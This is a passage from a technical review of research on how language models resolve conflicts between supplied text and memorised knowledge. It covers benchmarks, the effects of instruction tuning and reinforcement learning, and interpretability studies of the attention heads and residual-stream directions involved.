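A good reader would do much of this too. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" gives little reason to change one's mind, while "Suppose London is the capital" is a request to go along with the claim. The effects of baby talk and emotional language are harder to justify. Sarcasm was not significantly less persuasive, although sarcastic speakers mean the opposite of what they say.

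The appeal to authority also helps address a limitation of Schuster's fictional tables, because the models here knew the true answer. But the analysis compares the phrasings by rank, so it shows which ones tend to persuade more, not by how much.

### Text against a knowledge graph

A retrieval system may also draw on a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictQA, a benchmark in which triples and passages disagree. GPT-4o made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers put it into either the triples or a Wikipedia-style text. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might conflict.

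On 802 questions that either source could answer alone, a false triple did more harm than a false text. The table gives the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers for four of the twelve models:

| Model | No conflict | False triple | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

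Zhao and colleagues conclude that models trust short, explicit triples more than prose, but their results show that this preference depends on the kind of question. On 430 questions that require both sources, false text lowered the score by more points than false triples did for ten of the twelve models, including GPT-4o (35.6 points versus 21.6). Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general-purpose models trust triples more on these questions too.

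The scoring also makes the models look more easily misled than they were. In one example, a triple gives New York City as the place where Richard Nixon died, and a text gives Los Angeles. GPT-4o answered with both cities, which fairly summarizes the evidence but counts as a failure under exact-match scoring. The scores don't isolate trust in the sources either, since a model may already know where Nixon died.

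Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models more likely to follow the text. This improved the results of eleven of the twelve models when the triple was false, but made weaker models worse when the text was false. The models often cited the detail in the text to justify their choice, as GPT-4o did when it chose Los Angeles for Nixon. A false document can apparently be more persuasive if it is longer than a true one.

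### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on examples of requests and good replies. It often makes the model follow the supplied text less closely when that text is false. *Rewired or Gated?* reports this effect for short substitutions in all three of its model families, and Du and colleagues found it in most of the pairs they compared. Qwen3 is the main exception. The tuned 8-billion-parameter version accepted false statements 18.1 points more often than the base version, and Fouilhé and colleagues also found that Qwen3 answered from memory less often after further training.

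Du and colleagues mostly found that models follow the text less after tuning. They suggest that tuning teaches models to pay more attention to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that would more naturally explain an increase in text-following.

Goyal and colleagues offered a better explanation in 2025, which *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises. Training strengthens a model's reliance on memory when the model already knows the answers in many of the examples, because it can produce them without using the accompanying text. Examples in which the text contradicts memory should have the reverse effect, as edited passages did for T5 in Longpre's study.

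*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points to a related cause. Few of the replies in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on text supplied earlier in the conversation. Marking these few examples during training improved the models' performance on tasks that require reading a text.

Both explanations treat the change as a loss, while *Rewired or Gated?* treats the rejection of an unsupported falsehood as good judgement. The results for coherent passages offer some support for the paper's view. If tuning simply made models neglect the text, they should also have followed these passages less, but the rate barely fell. However, both versions followed them close to 100% of the time, which leaves little room to see a difference. These high rates also mean that any improvement in judgement did not extend to well-written falsehoods.

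### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts instead of giving it replies to imitate. Its effect on memory is hard to measure in an ordinary model, because nobody knows how strongly the model learned each fact. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million text games of their own design.

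In one game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool does. Let *v* be the share of changed games. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(*k*) = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) · 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>)

If 5% of games are changed, the probability π that the player is in a changed game is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. With one attempt left, the other tool succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 · (1 − π), so switching is better once π exceeds about 0.44. The player should try the key again after one failure and switch after two.

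Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the other tool 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching these probabilities. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The training made the models rely more, after one failure, on what they had already learned and, after two, on the new evidence, so it did not consistently favor either one.

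This worked only if a model already switched often enough to earn rewards for it, because the algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if they all fail. When models switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and training made switching even rarer. A run had about a 50% chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. When the starting rate was 1 in 232 but runs had four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 learned to switch, almost exactly as the expected number of such groups predicted.

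By analogy, a model that almost never questions a document might not learn to do so from rewards alone. But the evidence in these games is the model's own failed action, not a passage, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the game on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time when its learned association between object and tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. OLMo 3 couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to test reinforcement learning on it.

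## What the model's internal workings show

Suppose two models read "The capital of Poland is London" and both then give London as the capital. One never learned that the capital is Warsaw, while the other learned it but followed the text. Their answers alone don't distinguish these cases. Asking for the capital without the text (a closed-book question) helps, but it doesn't show what happens inside the second model when the text is present. The model might recall Warsaw and then discard it, or it might not recall Warsaw at all. To find out which, researchers measure and change the model's internal computations.

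### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every layer adds its output to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and seems to store many of the facts. The total at the last token determines the next word, so researchers can estimate how much one head adds to the score of "Warsaw" or "London". They can also intervene by changing a head's output while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes.

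Models seem to follow a text largely because of attention. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in texts of 31 lines. Models with attention repeated the falsehood 93.5–100% of the time, even when they had learned the true fact. Mamba, a design without attention, kept its own answer on 20–68% of the items, compared with at most 4.2% for Pythia, which uses attention.

The choice between the answer from memory and the answer from the text also shows up late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream into word probabilities after each layer. In every model family, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

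### Scaling a single head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for individual attention heads that favour one source. Their experiment, which Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated, used 62,992 prompts about capital cities.

Their main model was the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, which has 384 heads. They took 100 prompts that it had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the text, and calculated a score for each head:

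*d* = *h* · *u*(Warsaw) − *h* · *u*(London)

Here *h* is what the head adds to the residual stream, and *u* is the direction that raises a given word's score. Yu and colleagues call a head a memory head if *d* is consistently positive, which means it favours the memorised capital, and an in-context head if *d* is consistently negative.

They then multiplied the output of one head by a constant. Multiplying a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of text answers from 26% to 86.2% over all the prompts and reduced memory answers from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the text answers.) Strengthening an in-context head added only about 12 percentage points to the share of text answers.

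Multiplying by −0.7 reverses the head's effect, so that it makes the capital it used to promote less likely, whereas multiplying by zero would only remove the effect. The experiment therefore shows that one head can change the answer, but not that this head normally decides it.

Making the model rely on memory was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that came from memory only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since the feed-forward blocks store much of the model's knowledge.

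The result also did not hold on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many kinds of fact, such as which company developed a computer chip. With the same heads and multipliers, the model gave fewer memory answers, fewer text answers and more invalid answers. Yu and colleagues had already found that the memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so the head probably helps the model recall places rather than separate truth from falsehood.

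### Facts that a model can guess

Another possible reason for the failure is that CounterFact is a poor test of memory, because a model can guess many of its answers from the wording. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". A model could know where Lindgren was born, or it could guess from her Swedish-sounding name.

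Researchers examined the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier studies had treated as facts the model knows. They judged that the model probably relied on surface cues in the wording for 510 of them, and that it was unlikely to have memorised 365 because the subjects are too obscure. The two groups may overlap, so the counts can't be added. Both counts are estimates because, for example, a cue in the wording doesn't prove that the model used it.

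Saynova and colleagues built new datasets that separate recalled facts, answers based on cues, and guesses. They then used causal tracing, a method that scrambles the model's representation of the subject and restores it one part at a time to see which parts bring the answer back. For recalled facts, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most, as earlier work on CounterFact had concluded. Guesses and answers based on cues did not show this pattern.

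The average over a roughly equal mix of the three kinds looked like the result for recalled facts alone. A researcher who saw only this average would draw the wrong conclusion about two thirds of the items. The earlier conclusion about where models store facts still holds for real recall, but an average over CounterFact can't show how many of its items involve recall.

Conflict studies that use CounterFact therefore have the same problem with guesses as Xie's data. Yu and colleagues kept only CounterFact items that the model answered correctly without the false statement, and a correct guess passes that filter. For some items, the model may have had no memory for a memory head to retrieve. However, the count of 510 is for GPT-2 XL, and Pythia's could differ.

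### Removing heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, treated memory heads and context heads as two groups that work against each other. To find them, they tested each head in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a false capital and record every head's output.
2. Run it again with an unknown-word symbol in place of the false capital, and record the outputs.
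3. Repeat the first run with all heads fixed at their original outputs except one, which gets its output from the second run.

If the third run makes the answer from the text less likely relative to the answer from memory, the attention head being tested was helping the model use the text. Jin and colleagues then set the outputs of the most important context heads to zero to make the model favour its memory, or set those of the memory heads to zero to make it favour the text.

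In tests on capital cities, removing context heads raised the average share of memory answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of text answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. By comparison, instructing GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered its share of memory answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, though the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

The heads found using capitals also worked for official languages and for the countries and continents that places belong to. Jin and colleagues call these heads universal, but all of these facts are geographical, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of specialisation that Yu and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues also warn that removing the heads could damage other functions they may have.

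In one of their experiments, the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a capital, and GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. The tests by Xie and colleagues and in ConflictBank that gave models a passage for each side may have the same problem, as some of the replies counted as memory answers may have come from the text.

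### Running the model twice

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong dispute the division into two groups. They compared short false statements with coherent false passages, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text answer after a short statement. With a coherent passage, removing two of those four had the opposite effect, lowering it by 13 and 17 points. (The paper calls the four "context heads", although by Jin's definition they would be memory heads. The reversal is the same either way.)

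Combining removals didn't reliably help either. With a coherent passage, the probability of the memory answer was 0.03. Changing the most useful component raised it to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so the later heads may no longer do what they did when tested alone.

Li, Chen and Tong show mathematically how one head can serve both sources. In their simplified two-layer model, a second-layer head can attend to the answer in the text or to the subject of a memorised fact. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be how strongly it attends to each, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answer. The model gives the memory answer if

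exp(*C*₁) · *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) · *C*₄

and otherwise the text answer. If *C*₁ = 2 and the other three are 1, the two sides are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the text wins. But the head can find the answer in the text only with help from a head in the first layer. Without that help, it switches to the memorised fact. A method that had labelled both as context heads would remove the second one too, and lose the memory answer with it.

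JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice") first uses only four examples to look for attention heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict. It then runs the model once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. Because the saved outputs come from an unaltered run, changes to other heads can't distort them.

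The table shows the share of correct answers from memory, averaged over six kinds of fact. The single-run version is JuICE without the saved outputs.

| Model and method | No conflict | False statement | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin's head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
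| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Jin's head removal | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Single run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

In Llama 2, removing heads worked as well as JuICE on short false statements, the kind of conflict Jin and colleagues designed head removal for, but much worse on coherent passages. In Gemma, removing heads also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, from 78.1% to 61.2%, so the warning about the heads' other functions was justified. JuICE had the advantage that its heads were chosen with several kinds of conflict in mind, but comparison with its single-run version shows that the second run also made a large difference.

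The disagreement implies that "memory head" and "context head" describe what a head does with a particular kind of prompt, rather than a fixed part of the model. Labels assigned by testing the model on one-sentence falsehoods may therefore be wrong when it reads a retrieved article.

The last column also helps tell apart the two models that both answer "London". After a coherent false passage, Llama 2 almost never gave the memory answer, yet JuICE restored its accuracy to the level it had without a conflict. Li, Chen and Tong chose the heads using only capital cities, but the method also recovered athletes' sports and books' authors, so it can't have supplied the answers itself. This is strong evidence that Llama 2 still held most of the facts it seemed to have lost.

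### Reading a conflict before the answer

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether a conflict can be detected before the model produces a word. They gave Llama 3 8B passages that either agreed with or contradicted its memory. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of passage using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and reached about 90% by layers 13 and 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the text or its memory, did best at layer 16. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of about 80% at layer 13 for detecting conflicts in the same model.

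Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal mechanism for identifying conflicts. However, their main results use passages edited by entity substitution, which often makes a passage inconsistent with itself. The probe could be detecting that inconsistency instead. A good control would be to test the probe on edited passages about facts the model never learned, where it should detect no conflict with memory.

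*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) keeps the passage and question the same and changes only the instruction to follow either the passage or the model's own knowledge, so any internal difference must come from the instruction.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying how authoritative a false claim sounds, from "The grass is definitely purple" to an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates the two versions. Adding this direction while Qwen2.5 7B processed the rumour prompts raised the share of answers that followed the text from 14% to 76%.

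But a large artificial push along a direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Shih and colleagues therefore swapped the values that occurred naturally in matched pairs of prompts. On average, each swap reproduced about 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. They report these results as 68%, 56% and 30% because they add together the effects of swapping both ways, so reproducing the whole effect would score 200%. Random directions had almost no effect, so this direction contributes, but most of the effect of authority remains unexplained.

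In another test, on facts about countries and US states, a probe could identify the claim's authority almost perfectly at every layer. Changing that signal at any one layer moved the share of answers that followed the text by less than 4 percentage points. The successful swaps covered eight layers, so the weaker intervention may explain part of the difference.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found that directions in the hidden state with almost no direct effect on the model's choice of words matter for reading the text but hardly at all for recall. When they shuffled this part of the hidden state between tokens in four layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of items from Longpre's edited passages on which the model preferred the text answer fell from 88% to 22%. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by at most 2 points. A control that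 did similar damage to general language ability lowered recall by 14 to 17 points and the preference for the text by only 7. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for the text fell less, from 83% to 65%.

In the shuffled model, the memorized answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated wrong answer, by almost the same amount. Preventing a model from using a text is therefore not enough to make it answer from memory.

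### Contradictions learned in training

ConflictBank's training experiment showed that contradictory training texts make a model less accurate, but not where in the model the contradiction takes effect. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou investigated this by comparing their two copies of each model, one trained on contradictory biographies and the other on consistent ones. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the consistent copy kept growing more certain, while the other became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

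The researchers then tried to switch the model's answer on the contradictory copy from one version of a fact to the other. They either replaced a whole layer's attention output with the output from the consistent copy or used JuICE on selected heads. They repeated this with altered facts about real subjects from DynamicQA. The table shows how often the answer switched.

| Model | Layer, invented people | Layer, real subjects | JuICE, invented people | JuICE, real subjects |
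|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Both methods worked less well on real subjects, probably because many of the competing answers had already appeared in the models' original training data. Heads that supported only one of the two answers were also rarer for facts about these subjects.

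Pham, Borkakoty and Hou found no single set of attention heads that handles every contradiction. They suggest that different heads retrieve each version of the fact and the stronger signal determines the answer. Heads that mattered in at least half of the cases switched the answer only 5–52% of the time for invented people and 3–29% for real subjects. Few heads met that threshold, only five in GPT-2 XL, so a more careful search could still find a shared mechanism.

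### The models behind this evidence

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues analysed heads in models of up to 2.8 billion, and the work on contradictory training facts used models of up to 4 billion. Two studies from 2026 included larger models. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* mainly probed Llama 3.1 8B for conflicts between texts, then found the same main trends in gpt-oss-20b. Fouilhé and colleagues took layer-by-layer measurements in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but these show only at which layer the two answers separate, not which heads are responsible.

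These are all open models, because the methods need access to hidden states. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on GPT-5.5 or Claude, whose developers don't release the parameters. The same heads or layers may not matter in those models, since heads in a single small model changed roles when a passage replaced a sentence.
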